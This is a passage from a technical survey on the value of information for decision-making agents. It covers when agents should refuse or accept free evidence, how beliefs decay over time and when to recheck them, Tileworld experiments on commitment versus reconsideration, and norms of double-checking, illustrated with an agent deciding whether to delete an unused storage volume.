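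so the agent prefers bet A. A free test would reveal whether state 3 is the true one. If it is, both bets pay 0. If it isn't, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 become 1/3 and 2/3, bet A is worth 1.11, and bet B is worth 1.22. The agent can therefore predict that testing will lead it to take bet B whenever the choice matters. It now values that plan at only 0.14, so it refuses the test. An agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer bet B both before and after, and would value the test at 0.

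The agent's preference between the bets changes even though the test only rules out a state in which they pay the same. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that such states should not affect the preference. According to Ye, Peter Wakker identified this violation as a key reason why rival theories often lead agents to refuse free information. Some philosophers count these refusals as an objection to the rival theories. Neth replies that the objection is now much weaker, since an expected utility maximizer that doubts its own updating also refuses free information.

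Ye defends the value of evidence differently, by supposing that the agent is resolute, meaning that it carries out whichever available plan looked best before it learned anything. After the test, it can still follow the plan "take bet A whatever the result", so it can't do worse than it would have done without testing. More informative evidence allows more plans, and Ye concludes that a resolute agent should always prefer it to less informative evidence when both are free. But if the test rules out state 3, the agent must take bet A, worth 1.11, even though bet B is worth 1.22 by its own current standards. Anyone who thinks a rational agent must choose the option that is best by its current standards will reject resoluteness and have to accept that this agent refuses the test.

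### Agents without precise credences

An agent with little evidence may have no precise credence. Bradley and Steele represent such an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and the agent can bet that a marble drawn from it is black, gaining 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white.

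Before the agent knows which urn it is, its credence in black is exactly 0.5, and the bet is worth 1. If the agent learns which urn it is, its credence spreads to the full range from 0 to 1, since that urn might hold any number of black marbles. The bet's expected utility then ranges from −1 to 3. This spreading is called dilation, and it happens whichever urn the coin selects.

What the agent should do about it depends on its decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, an agent takes the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. If it learns the urn, it will decline the bet, because the bet's lowest expected utility is then −1 and declining gives 0. If it doesn't learn the urn, it will bet, for an expected utility of 1. So it should accept any loss of utility smaller than 1 to avoid the information.

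Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every probability function in the set. Under this rule, an agent who learns the urn may then either bet or decline. According to the probability function on which urn X holds all the black marbles, learning could lead to an expected utility of 1.5 if the agent bets only on X, 1 if it bets on both, 0 if it bets on neither, or −0.5 if it bets only on Y. Paying a small amount to avoid learning is worth slightly less than 1, which is within that range, so neither option clearly beats the other and the agent may choose either. Bradley and Steele prove that learning free evidence is always permissible under this rule.

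Bradley and Steele's conclusion is weaker than Good's. Under the permissive rule, an agent may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence, which seems irrational. They accept this and argue only that a theory should never require such a payment. They think no plausible rule for imprecise agents does better, because a rule that ranks every pair of options must violate the independence axiom, which leads to cases where the agent has to avoid evidence. A designer can do a little better by adding an instruction to look whenever looking is free. The rule always permits looking, so the instruction never conflicts with it.

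The agent may not want the evidence, even though Good's theorem applies to each probability function in its set. Bradley and Steele explain this by comparing the set to a committee. Each member would want to learn which urn it is if that member alone would then decide how to bet. But the committee decides together, so a member may prefer that it decide before the evidence makes its members disagree.

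### When the decision to look is evidence

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take just that box. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that you perform it, so its followers take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it can cause. Its followers take both boxes, since the million is already in the opaque box or not.

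Now suppose you may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor is just as reliable for people who get this offer. Skyrms points out that a follower of evidential decision theory will refuse to look. If they look, they will take both boxes whatever they see, and taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem does hold in causal decision theory, provided that the information is free and changes only the agent's beliefs about the state of the world.

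Schwarz disputes this with a case in which you can take a black or a white box and, before choosing, can look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to, and left the other box empty. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth an expected $1 by your present credences. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth $0.50 by the same credences. A follower of causal decision theory therefore refuses to look, even though the rain doesn't affect the payoffs.

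*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) discusses a similar case from Patrick Maher. You can bet that a coin in a black box lies heads up, gaining 1 if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong. Before choosing, you may look in a white box. A psychologist whose predictions are 60 per cent reliable left the coin heads up if he predicted that you would look. Your credence in heads is 0.5, but looking would therefore raise it to 0.6.

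Suppose that what you see in the white box is equally likely to leave your credence in heads at 0.7 or at 0.5. At 0.7 you would bet, for an expected utility of 0.1, and at 0.5 you would decline. This plan is worth 0.05 by the credence of 0.6 that you will have after deciding to look. But causal decision theory requires you to use your present credence of 0.5, which makes the plan worth about −0.08. So a follower of causal decision theory refuses to look, even though looking cannot change the coin.

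Dziurosz-Serafinowicz recommends a modified theory called principled ratificationism. Under this theory, an agent may not choose an act if, supposing it has chosen that act, it expects another act to do better. He proves that looking at free evidence always passes this test under certain assumptions, including that the agent trusts its later credences. Once you suppose you have decided to look, 0.05 is better than the 0 you get by declining straight away. If the white box is more informative and leaves your credence at 0.8 or 0.4, looking is the only act that passes.

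The theory can leave you with no permitted act, a problem that Dziurosz-Serafinowicz acknowledges. In an example of Andy Egan's, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and you are confident both that you aren't one and that only a psychopath would press it. Neither pressing the button nor leaving it alone passes the test, even though leaving it alone seems better.

### When the agent cannot tell which answer it got

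Good's theorem assumes that the possible answers are mutually exclusive, but Ye describes a case in which they overlap. A clock with no markings has one hand, which points to one of four evenly spaced positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. From a distance, you can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If it is at 1, you learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2. If it is at 2, you learn that it is at 1, 2 or 3.

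You may bet that the number is odd, bet that it is even, or decline. Either bet wins $0.40 or loses $0.60, so you should decline if you don't look. Suppose you look and the hand is at 2. Two of the three positions your evidence leaves open are odd, so you become 2/3 confident that the number is odd, bet on odd, and lose. The same happens at every position, because even numbers have two odd neighbours and vice versa, so looking guarantees that you lose $0.60.

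One reply is that you should also take into account that you got this evidence and no other. You learn "4, 1 or 2" only when the hand is at 1, so an agent that could identify its evidence would know the position exactly and win every time. Schwarz makes the general point that learning something usually involves learning that you have learned it. But the case assumes that you can't identify your evidence. Externalists about evidence, who think this happens, will say that you can't make the correction.

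A program can often make this correction by recording the exact reading it received and conditioning on having received it, using what it knows about when the instrument produces that reading. Where a program can't do this, Ye's resolute agent still avoids the loss by keeping to its earlier plan to decline the bet, even though its new credences favour betting.

### When others know that the agent has looked

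Others may treat an agent differently if they can see that it has looked. Suppose a company's old storage volume holds a dataset that another firm wants to buy. The data is equally likely to be intact or corrupted. Intact data is worth 20 to the buyer and 12 to the seller, and corrupted data is worth nothing to either. The price is 9. The seller's agent can check the data for free before deciding whether to sell, but the buyer can't check it.

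If the seller doesn't check, it sells, because 9 is more than the 6 it expects from keeping the data. The buyer accepts, since it expects a value of 10. If the seller checks, it will keep intact data, which is worth 12 to it, and sell only corrupted data. A buyer who knows that the seller has checked will therefore refuse. The seller's payoffs are:

| | Data intact | Data corrupted | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
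| Seller doesn't check | 9 (sells) | 9 (sells) | 9 |
| Seller checks in secret | 12 (keeps) | 9 (sells) | 10.5 |
| Seller checks and the buyer knows | 12 (keeps) | 0 (buyer refuses) | 6 |

The information is worth 1.5 if the buyer doesn't suspect anything and −3 if the buyer knows. Changing the price wouldn't help. At a price below 12, the seller offers only corrupted data, and at 12 or more, the data isn't worth its expected price to the buyer, even if the seller offers it whether it's intact or corrupted. The seller could benefit from showing the buyer the result only if it could then sell intact data for more than 18.

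The best defence of Good's theorem is that it holds if other people's behaviour stays fixed, as it does when the check is secret. But a seller can't count on secrecy. A buyer who thinks the chance of a secret check is above about 18 per cent will refuse to buy at the price of 9. The seller may therefore benefit from proving that it hasn't looked, for example by encrypting the data and leaving the key with a third party. The seller's ignorance also benefits the buyer, who expects to make 1 from the sale. According to Neth, Good observed in 1974 that his argument doesn't apply to decisions about whether someone else should learn more.

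### Uncertain evidence and other ways of updating

Information can be harmless even when an assumption of the theorem fails. Graves proved a version of the theorem for uncertain evidence, such as a blurred screenshot. It applies to an agent that updates by probability kinematics, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's generalization of conditionalization. Such an agent shifts its credences over a set of claims without becoming certain of any of them, and doesn't change its credences conditional on those claims.

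Skyrms explains that this works because an agent that can't list what it might see can still list the credences it might end up with and treat each one as a possible answer. Suppose the agent expects a screenshot to raise its credence that the volume is unused to 0.99, with probability 0.8, or lower it to 0.79, with probability 0.2. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is its present credence of 0.95. At 0.99 it would delete the volume, for an expected utility of 8.9, and at 0.79 it would leave the volume alone, for a utility of 0. Deleting the volume now has an expected utility of 4.5, so the screenshot is worth 0.8 × 8.9 − 4.5 = 2.62.

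The argument requires that the agent trusts its future credences. If it supposes that seeing the screenshot will leave it with a credence of 0.79, its present credence under that supposition must also be 0.79. Skyrms calls this condition M, and shows that Good's theorem holds for any belief change that satisfies it, even one with no describable evidence behind it. The change Ulysses expects from hearing the Sirens doesn't satisfy it, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't now think the rocks would be any safer if it did.

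*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to a different method, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's virtual conditionalization. The agent represents uncertain evidence by how much more likely that evidence would be if one claim were true than if another were. For example, suppose the agent's odds that the volume is unused are 19 to 1, and it thinks a colleague's vague reply is nine times as likely if the volume is unused as if it is in use. It multiplies its odds by nine, giving 171 to 1, or a credence of about 0.994. According to *The Value of Uncertain Evidence*, this version of the theorem is much less cognitively demanding for the agent than one based on Jeffrey's rule.

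Some agents that fall short of conditionalization can also accept free information safely. One that takes in only part of an answer, such as whether a log shows any writes but not when they happened, has in effect asked a less detailed question, and the theorem applies to that question. An agent that underreacts is safe too, if it moves each credence that matters to the payoffs the same fraction of the way towards its conditionalized value. The difference in expected utility between two acts changes in a straight line as the credences move. If a new act was no better at the start but is better partway, it must also be better at the end. So when such an agent changes its mind, it is right to do so. (Neth's result about the slightest doubt doesn't conflict with this, because its proof uses bets whose payoffs depend on the evidence itself, which the agent comes to know for certain.)

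The guarantee for underreacting agents covers only the choice between information and no information. Such an agent can do worse with a more detailed check than with a less detailed one. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.85 and moves only halfway to the credence the evidence supports. If a check supports 0.98, the agent moves to 0.915 and deletes the volume. A more detailed version of the same check would sometimes support 0.95 and otherwise 0.99. At 0.95, the agent would move only to 0.90, just below its threshold, and would leave the volume alone, although deletion would be worth 4.5.

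### A checklist for designers

A designer can use these questions to decide whether an agent should accept a free check. The first group concerns hidden costs, which belong in the calculation:

1. Does looking use something up or remove an option? Subtract the value of what the agent loses.
2. Is any outcome worth less to someone who knows the answer? List that outcome separately, with its own payoff.
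3. Can the agent always postpone its decision? Charge for the delay and set a deadline.
4. Can anyone else find out, or suspect, that the agent has looked? Work out how they will respond, and use the payoffs that result.

The remaining questions concern real refusals to learn, which can occur even when nothing is missing from the payoffs:

5. Might the agent misread or overreact to the answer? Estimate how often, and what the resulting choices would lose. If possible, fix the response in code before the answer arrives. If not, and the expected loss is more than the information is worth, withhold it.
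6. Does the agent give bad outcomes extra weight, or choose by the worst case? Either have it commit to a plan before it looks, or accept that it will sometimes refuse.
7. Does the agent have a range of credences? Use a rule under which looking is always permissible, and instruct it to look whenever looking is free.
8. Is the decision to look evidence about the facts? Check whether the agent values looking by the credences it has now or by those it will have once it has decided to look.
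9. Can the agent tell exactly which answer it got? If so, have it condition on having received that answer. If not, compare what it would do after each possible answer with what it would do without looking.

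## How long to keep a belief before checking it again

Agents mostly act on facts they observed earlier and are no longer looking at. Like Pollock's robot with its two meters, an agent tidying a cloud account looks at one storage volume, checks forty others, and comes back an hour or a week later to decide what to do with the first. This usually works because most facts stay true for some time after the agent observes them. The agent can't recheck everything before each step, so it needs to know how quickly its beliefs become unreliable.

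Pollock gives a formula. Suppose a property that holds at one moment has a probability ρ of still holding at the next, and a change is as likely to reverse as it was to happen. The probability that the property holds t moments after the agent observed it is then

½ + ½ × (2ρ − 1)^t

If ρ is 0.98 per day, the probability that the old observation still holds is 0.83 after ten days and 0.54 after sixty. It never drops below one half, because after enough time the property may have changed back and forth so often that the observation is no longer evidence either way.

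The decay also determines which of two conflicting observations an agent relies on. In Pollock's example, an object looks red at moment 1 and blue at moment 30, and his reasoning program, OSCAR, has to work out its colour at moment 50. By then the support for red has fallen to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1. The support for blue has had less time to fade, so the program concludes that the object is blue.

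Agents shouldn't carry some beliefs forward at all. Suppose an agent sees on Monday that a volume is attached to server A, and infers that it is attached to server A or server B. On Wednesday the agent learns that someone has detached the volume from A. If it carries the "A or B" belief forward to Friday, it will conclude that the volume is now attached to B, for which it has no evidence. Pollock bars agents from carrying such "or" claims forward, but he admits that he has no general theory of which claims they may carry forward. His program allows only simple statements, some of their negations, and combinations of these joined by "and".

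### Survival curves for facts

Early planning programs used a cruder rule and assumed that a fact stays true until something makes it false. Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, point out that such a program may have to believe a fact forever because it can't infer with certainty that anything has made it false. In a later paper, they give the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can easily predict that the newspaper will be gone by the next ride, but not who will take it or when.

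*Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) replaces a single rule for all facts with a separate survivor function for each kind of fact, which gives the probability that the fact is still true a given time after it became true. The paper's example is a robot foreman in a factory, which has to load trucks before the drivers lose patience and leave. If the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5 per cent every 15 minutes, it is 0.81 after an hour and 0.66 after two. This is exponential decay of the form e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of change and t is the time elapsed.

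If the robot is also unsure when the truck arrived, it multiplies the probability of each possible arrival time by the probability that the truck has stayed since then, and adds up the results. With exponential decay, the program can update this sum at each step without going back over the history, by multiplying the previous total by a constant and adding the probability that the truck arrived during that step.

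Dean and Kanazawa also use the decaying probability to decide when to reconsider a plan. When the planner commits to a schedule, it records its reasons and sets a threshold for the schedule's expected utility. It updates its estimate of that utility as time passes and reconsiders the schedule if the estimate drops below the threshold.

In *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream*, Rens uses expiry dates instead of curves. If rain in Cape Town usually lasts four hours, a traveller who hears that it is raining there can rely on the report if their flight lands in three hours, but not if it lands in six. The agent treats an observation as certain until it expires, then as a default assumption until newer observations override it. Rens acknowledges that both the certainty and the sudden switch are simplifications. The expiry period can depend on the circumstances but not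 on what the agent is about to do with the belief, and the storage volume example shows why it should depend on that too.

### The storage volume as the belief ages

Suppose 2 per cent of unused volumes come into use each day, and that once in use they stay in use. An agent that began with a credence of 0.95 that the volume is unused should, after t days without looking, have a credence of

0.95 × e^(−0.02t)

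Suppose too that a perfect check subtracts 6 from the value of the outcome. The agent can delete without checking, check first and delete only if the volume is unused, or leave the volume alone, which is worth 0. If the agent's credence that the volume is unused is c, deleting without checking is worth 110c − 100, as before, and checking first is worth 10c − 6.

| Age of belief | Credence | Value of the check | Delete without checking | Check first, after cost | Best course |
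|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.950 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Delete |
| 1 day | 0.931 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | Check |
| 2.2 days | 0.909 | 9.1 | 0 | 3.1 | Check |
| 10 days | 0.778 | 7.8 | −14.4 | 1.8 | Check |
| 23 days | 0.600 | 6.0 | −34.0 | 0 | Check or leave |
| 30 days | 0.521 | 5.2 | −42.7 | −0.8 | Leave |

Checking a new belief is worth 5, less than the 6 the agent would give up to do it, so the agent shouldn't check yet. The value of checking rises to 6 after about half a day and peaks at 9.09 after about 2.2 days, when the credence crosses the threshold for deletion and the agent is indifferent between deleting the volume and leaving it. From then on, the agent would leave the volume alone if it didn't check, so checking helps only if it reveals that deletion is safe, which becomes less likely every day. After about 23 days, checking is again worth less than 6, and the agent should leave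 the volume alone without checking.

An agent that keeps its credence fixed at 0.95 uses the first row of the table every day. It always values the check at 5, so it never checks, and it deletes the volume whenever it gets to the task. On day ten it expects to gain 4.5, but the true expected utility of deletion is about −14.4. Leaving the volume alone would have been better than deleting it by 14.4, and checking first would have been better by 16.2.

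With an initial credence p, a rate of change λ, a gain G from deleting an unused volume, a loss L from deleting one in use, and a check costing k, the check starts to be worth buying at an age of

(1/λ) × ln(p / (1 − k/L))

and stops at

(1/λ) × ln(pG / k)

If the first age is negative, the check is worth making immediately. It is not worth making at any age if k is more than GL/(G + L), which is 9.09 here. Both ages are proportional to 1/λ, so halving the rate of change, λ, doubles them.

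How long an agent can rely on a belief depends on the payoffs as much as on the belief's rate of decay. The undo window described earlier lowers the threshold for deletion to 0.5, so the agent can act on its old belief for about 32 days. The value of checking never exceeds 5, so it never reaches the 6 needed to justify a check. The belief and its rate of decay haven't changed, so a single expiry date for each fact can't be right for every action.

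The result of a check also becomes less reliable over time. If the agent makes a perfect check, finds the volume unused, and then waits five days, its credence that the volume is unused drops from 1 to 0.905, and it should no longer delete the volume. The agent should therefore check immediately before it acts. Better still, a designer can build the check into the delete command, so that the provider refuses the deletion if anything is attached to the volume.

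### Estimating the rate of change

The simplest estimate divides the number of changes by the total time during which a change could have happened. Suppose the company has followed 100 unused volumes for 30 days each. Of these, 45 came into use, after 13.5 days on average, and 55 were still unused at the end. Together, the volumes were unused for 45 × 13.5 + 55 × 30, or about 2,258 days. Dividing the 45 changes by this total gives a rate of 2 per cent a day.

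Averaging only the 45 durations that ended would give a mean of 13.5 days and a rate of 7.4 per cent a day, which is too high because it leaves out the volumes that outlasted the study. Dean and Kanazawa may make a similar error, since their program learns how long drivers will wait only from trucks that left without being loaded. The drivers whose trucks the robot did load might have waited longer. The program also errs in the opposite direction by treating the average stay as the half-life of the exponential curve. The half-life is only 69 per cent of the mean, so the estimated rate is about 31 per cent too low.

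The shape of the curve can be wrong as well as the rate. Exponential decay is steepest at the start, but many facts stay true for a while and then stop being true at around the same age. Dean and Kanazawa describe two trucks that arrive at different times. Under exponential decay, the probability that the first truck is still there soon becomes so low that further delay hardly changes it, so the planner loads the second truck first, which is probably wrong. They add an initial period with no decay, and the program sets its length so that only the shortest 5 per cent of stays end within it. If attaching a volume at the company required an approval that took two days, a belief that a volume was unused, with no request pending, would not decay for two days, and every age in the table would go up by two days.

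A sudden drop in a survivor curve is useful evidence. Dean and Kanazawa's foreman might notice that several drivers leave whenever a loudspeaker announces that the factory will close in 15 minutes. An agent might likewise find that volumes come into use mostly on Mondays, when teams release new software, and so check on Monday afternoons instead of every few days. It would then have to re-estimate the rate for the other days, because the old 2 per cent included the Monday changes. Dean and Kanazawa concede that their method tends to count such events twice.

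Credence also decays differently when some volumes are more stable than others. Suppose half the unused volumes never come back into use and the other half do so at 4 per cent a day. The average rate starts at 2 per cent, but after 30 days the credence has fallen only to 0.62, compared with 0.52 in the table, and the check is worth making until about day 33. If the agent checks on day 30 and finds the volume still unused, the volume is more likely to be stable, because most of the unstable ones would be back in use by then. The agent's credence that the volume is stable rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and the rate it should use from then on falls to about 0.9 per cent a day. So an agent has good reason to lengthen the interval between checks as a belief keeps passing them.

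Even an estimate of the rate that is ten times too low is much better than none. If the true rate is 2 per cent but the agent uses 0.2 per cent, it doesn't start checking until its belief is 5.3 days old. Just before then, it will delete the volume without looking, for a true expected utility of −6.0, when checking first would have given 2.5. That difference of about 8.5 is the most this agent can lose through its bad estimate. An agent that uses 20 per cent gives up on the volume after 2.3 days, when a check would still have had a net expected utility of 3.1. A designer who is unsure of the rate should therefore err on the high side. An agent with a frozen credence in effect uses a rate of zero, and its losses approach 100 as the belief gets older.

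### Planning when looking has a price

The calculations so far treat the time of the decision as fixed. Often an agent can also choose when to look and when to act, and can look more than once. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and plans from its credences. In Rens's description, the model specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely each observation is in each state, and what reward each action brings. To update its credences, the agent first works out how the state may have changed, then conditions on what it observed. For the volume, the first step multiplies the credence by e^(−0.02) each day, and the second sets it to 1 or 0 if the agent has made a perfect check.

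As in the earlier fire example, checking is an action like any other, and here its immediate reward is −6. The planner calculates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best plan from the resulting credences.

Suppose the company allows deletions only during a maintenance window in five days. If the agent checks now and finds the volume unused, its credence at the window will be 0.905, too low to delete, so it will have lost 6 for no benefit. Waiting to check at the window is worth 10 × 0.86 − 6 = 2.6. An agent that only compared today's value of information with the loss from checking today might have checked now (if that loss had been 4, say) and then had to check again at the window.

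A different pattern arises when an agent relies on a belief continuously. Suppose the agent leaves the volume out of the nightly backup for as long as it believes that nobody uses it, and each day that the volume is in use without a backup loses 10 in expectation. Checking every day would be expensive, and never checking would eventually be worse. If checks cost k, changes happen at a rate λ, and each day of undetected change loses ℓ, the cost per day of checking every T days is roughly

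k/T + λℓT/2

The first term is the price of the checks, spread over the interval. The second is the expected loss, since a change that happens during an interval goes unnoticed for half of it on average. The sum is smallest when

T = √(2k / (λℓ))

With k at 6, λ at 0.02 and ℓ at 10, the agent should check about every eight days. Because the interval depends on a square root, an agent whose estimate of λ is a quarter of the true value will check half as often as it should, and its average daily cost will rise by only 25%.

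### Bold and cautious agents

Checking also takes time, and the world keeps changing while an agent checks. Researchers began to test this trade-off around 1990 in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles while holes and obstacles appear and disappear. The agent has to decide how long to follow its current plan before stopping to check whether it is still the best one. An agent that doesn't reconsider is relying on old beliefs, because it assumes that the hole it is heading for is still there and that no better one has appeared.

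Kinny and Georgeff ran the experiments in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) in a simplified Tileworld. Simari and Parsons describe the setup in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. There were no tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole. It saw the whole grid at no cost and planned a correct route to one hole at a time. The experimenters could vary how many steps the world took for each step the agent took, and how many steps the agent spent making a plan. A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every action. According to Simari and Parsons, Kinny and Georgeff found that an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information it had, and how reliably its actions worked.

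In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer version of Tileworld. Agents had to refuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole, so they had more to think about. Pollack ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

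More committed agents tended to do better. The most committed agent, which seldom reconsidered until it had finished its plan, outscored the least committed at every rate of change. The gap was modest but statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank, and in the fastest world both agents failed at almost everything. Pollack's explanation is that a faster world favours commitment because there are more options to think about and less time for thinking, but also favours reconsidering because each missed opportunity is more serious.

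Pollack's cautious agents never overtook the committed ones, however fast the world changed. This result is in tension with a common argument for caution. In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) argue that an agent in a rapidly changing world should deliberate a lot, to avoid pursuing goals that have become impossible, and that an agent in a more static world can mostly carry on.

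The price of reconsidering may account for the difference. Take an agent that always has a hole ten squares away. The bold agent walks the whole distance before it finds out whether the hole is still there. The cautious agent gives up as soon as the hole vanishes, but spends extra time at every step. The number of holes each fills in 100 ticks is:

| | Holes vanish at 1% per tick | Holes vanish at 10% per tick |
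|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Cautious, reconsidering takes 0.1 tick | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Cautious, reconsidering takes 0.5 tick | 6.2 | 2.9 |

When reconsidering is quick, the bold agent does better in the slowly changing world and the cautious agent does better in the fast-changing one, as Parsons and colleagues would expect. When reconsidering is slow, the bold agent does better in both. Constant checking in a fast-changing world is therefore justified only if the checks are quick compared with the changes they are meant to catch.

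These experiments compare policies only with one another, not with the best possible play. Simari and Parsons tried to find the best play by treating Tileworld as a planning problem and solving it in advance for every possible state. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states, a 5 × 5 grid about 839 million, and a 7 × 7 grid about 10^16, so exact solutions soon become impossible. They therefore used approximations, such as considering only the nearest few holes. On the 7 × 7 grid these beat an agent that chose a goal and reconsidered from time to time, but on a 20 × 20 grid that simpler agent did better. The setup also made planning easier, because every agent could see the whole grid. If observing used up time or other resources, the planner would also have to plan over credences.

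### Deciding when to reconsider

An agent can decide each time whether to reconsider its intentions, rather than always being bold or always being cautious. Parsons and colleagues propose that it should reconsider when, and only when, doing so will change its intentions. This resembles the rule that information has value only if it could change a decision. The standard is stricter than that rule because it requires that reconsidering will change the agent's intentions, not just that it could. An agent can't know this beforehand, so it may be right to reconsider even when nothing changes. The standard is also laxer because it accepts any change, though a change that gains 1 doesn't justify deliberation that loses 3.

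In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge treat deliberation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the loss from the time it takes. Before each step of its current plan, the agent estimates the value of deliberating and the value of carrying out the step. It carries out the step unless deliberating looks better. Schut and Wooldridge report that an agent using this method outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld.

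Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge that their method is demanding, because the agent must already know the probabilities that govern how its world changes, and these must stay fixed. The method also assumes that the agent acts immediately after one round of deliberation, so, like other forms of one-step lookahead, it can miss cases where only a series of steps is useful.

*Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, by Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, describes a simulated factory robot that relies on rougher estimates. The robot, Milou, has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. Ten times a second, its navigation system rates the adequacy of the current route from 0 to 1, and a large drop prompts a slower program to reconsider the goal. When Milou finds the main door to room A closed, the rating falls to 0. The navigation system finds another route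 through a cluttered corridor but rates it at only 0.2. The slower program then sends Milou to room B first.

Parsons and colleagues note that, in the same scenario, the navigation system doesn't keep its belief about the closed door for long. After room B, Milou heads for the main door again and finds it still closed. The rating drops and the program reconsiders, but this time there is no alternative, so Milou takes the corridor. By the strict standard, reconsidering this second time was a mistake because it changed nothing, though the drop in the rating was a good reason to do it. On the way to the laboratory, Milou tries the door again, and someone has opened it. Forgetting the closed door wasted one trip and saved a detour on another, and we can't tell from a single simulated run which matters more on average.

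Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, objects that the existing principles either apply only to particular tasks or require too much computation. The second objection has force, since working out at every step whether to think uses up some of the time that thinking less would save. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when some incompatible option is valuable enough along a dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For the volume, the signal might be a changed size or a new label in a listing that the agent has to read anyway. Some changes give no such signal, though. A service that only reads from the volume would change neither its size nor its label, so the agent would need its decay curve to prompt a check.

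### Does believing something settle the question?

The discussion so far treats a belief as a credence that an agent may test whenever testing is worthwhile. Some philosophers think that belief rules out further inquiry. Jane Friedman, for example, defends a norm against inquiring into a question while believing an answer to it. Saying "the volume is unused, but is it unused?" does sound confused. The norm also fits the way beliefs let a thinker with limited time stop considering a question. If believing that a volume was unused left the question as open as before, it is hard to see what forming the belief would achieve.

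Double-checking is the main counterexample to the ban on inquiring into what one already believes. Someone who remembers locking the front door may go back and try the handle before leaving for a month, and this seems sensible even if they never stopped believing that the door was locked. Elise Woodard argues that a person can rationally double-check even what they know, because a second look can make them certain or make their belief more resistant to misleading evidence later. Arianna Falbo also rejects the ban.

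A defender of the norm can say that people who double-check suspend their belief until they have looked. But the traveller would still tell a neighbour that the door was locked, and has no new evidence that it isn't. The defender can also say that the traveller is asking a different question, such as whether their memory is reliable. That may be true in some cases, but a traveller who is worried about burglars wants to know whether the door is locked, and would be just as happy to hear from the neighbour that it was.

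Attaching a date to each belief, as before, resolves part of the dispute. "Was it unused on Monday?" can stay settled while "Is it unused on Friday?" is open, so even Friedman's norm permits another look on Friday. The remaining dispute is over whether an agent may recheck its answer about the same moment.

Whether it is rational to double-check a belief depends largely on what a belief is. If it is just a high credence, say anything above 0.9, then double-checking can be rational. An agent that has just formed a credence of 0.95 that the volume is unused should pay up to 5 to make sure, whether or not we say it believes the claim. If believing something means treating it as certain when deciding what to do, any check that costs something will look like a waste. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder defend a position in between, on which believing a claim means treating it as true by default in one's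 reasoning. The default can give way when a mistake would be serious enough. An agent could work this way by treating "volume unused" as a fact when it summarizes the account, but going back to the credence and date behind it before running a delete command.

A similar question arises for intentions. Michael Bratman holds that a planner with limited resources should generally not reconsider earlier intentions, and that the planner is often right to leave them alone out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. Such a habit can be worth having even if the planner sometimes sticks to a plan they would have changed on reconsidering it. Bratman limits his account to avoid a kind of rule-worship, in which someone follows a rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better. His argument only partly applies to beliefs, because sticking to a plan helps other people coordinate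 with the planner, whereas nobody benefits when an agent keeps believing that a volume is unused when it isn't.

An agent can double-check without checking endlessly, because each result changes the value of the next check. After the monitoring service from the earlier example answers "unused", even a perfect second check made immediately is worth only about 0.6. Asking the same service again is worth nothing if it would only repeat its first answer from the same data. A second check is worth most when it comes from a source whose errors are independent of the first source's, when a mistake would cause a large loss, or when enough time has passed for the answer to have changed.

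## Whether to accept information that arrives

An agent also receives information it never asked for. A colleague may write that the volume is in use after all, or a user may tell the agent that its last answer was wrong. The message may be false, so the agent has to decide how far to change its beliefs. Logicians treat a belief as a sentence that an agent either holds or doesn't. The probabilistic approach uses credences, or degrees of belief, and takes into account how reliable the source is.

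### Adding, removing and revising beliefs

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard logical theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three ways to change such a set. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. To revise its beliefs to include "the volume is in use", an agent first contracts by "the volume is unused" and then expands by the new sentence.

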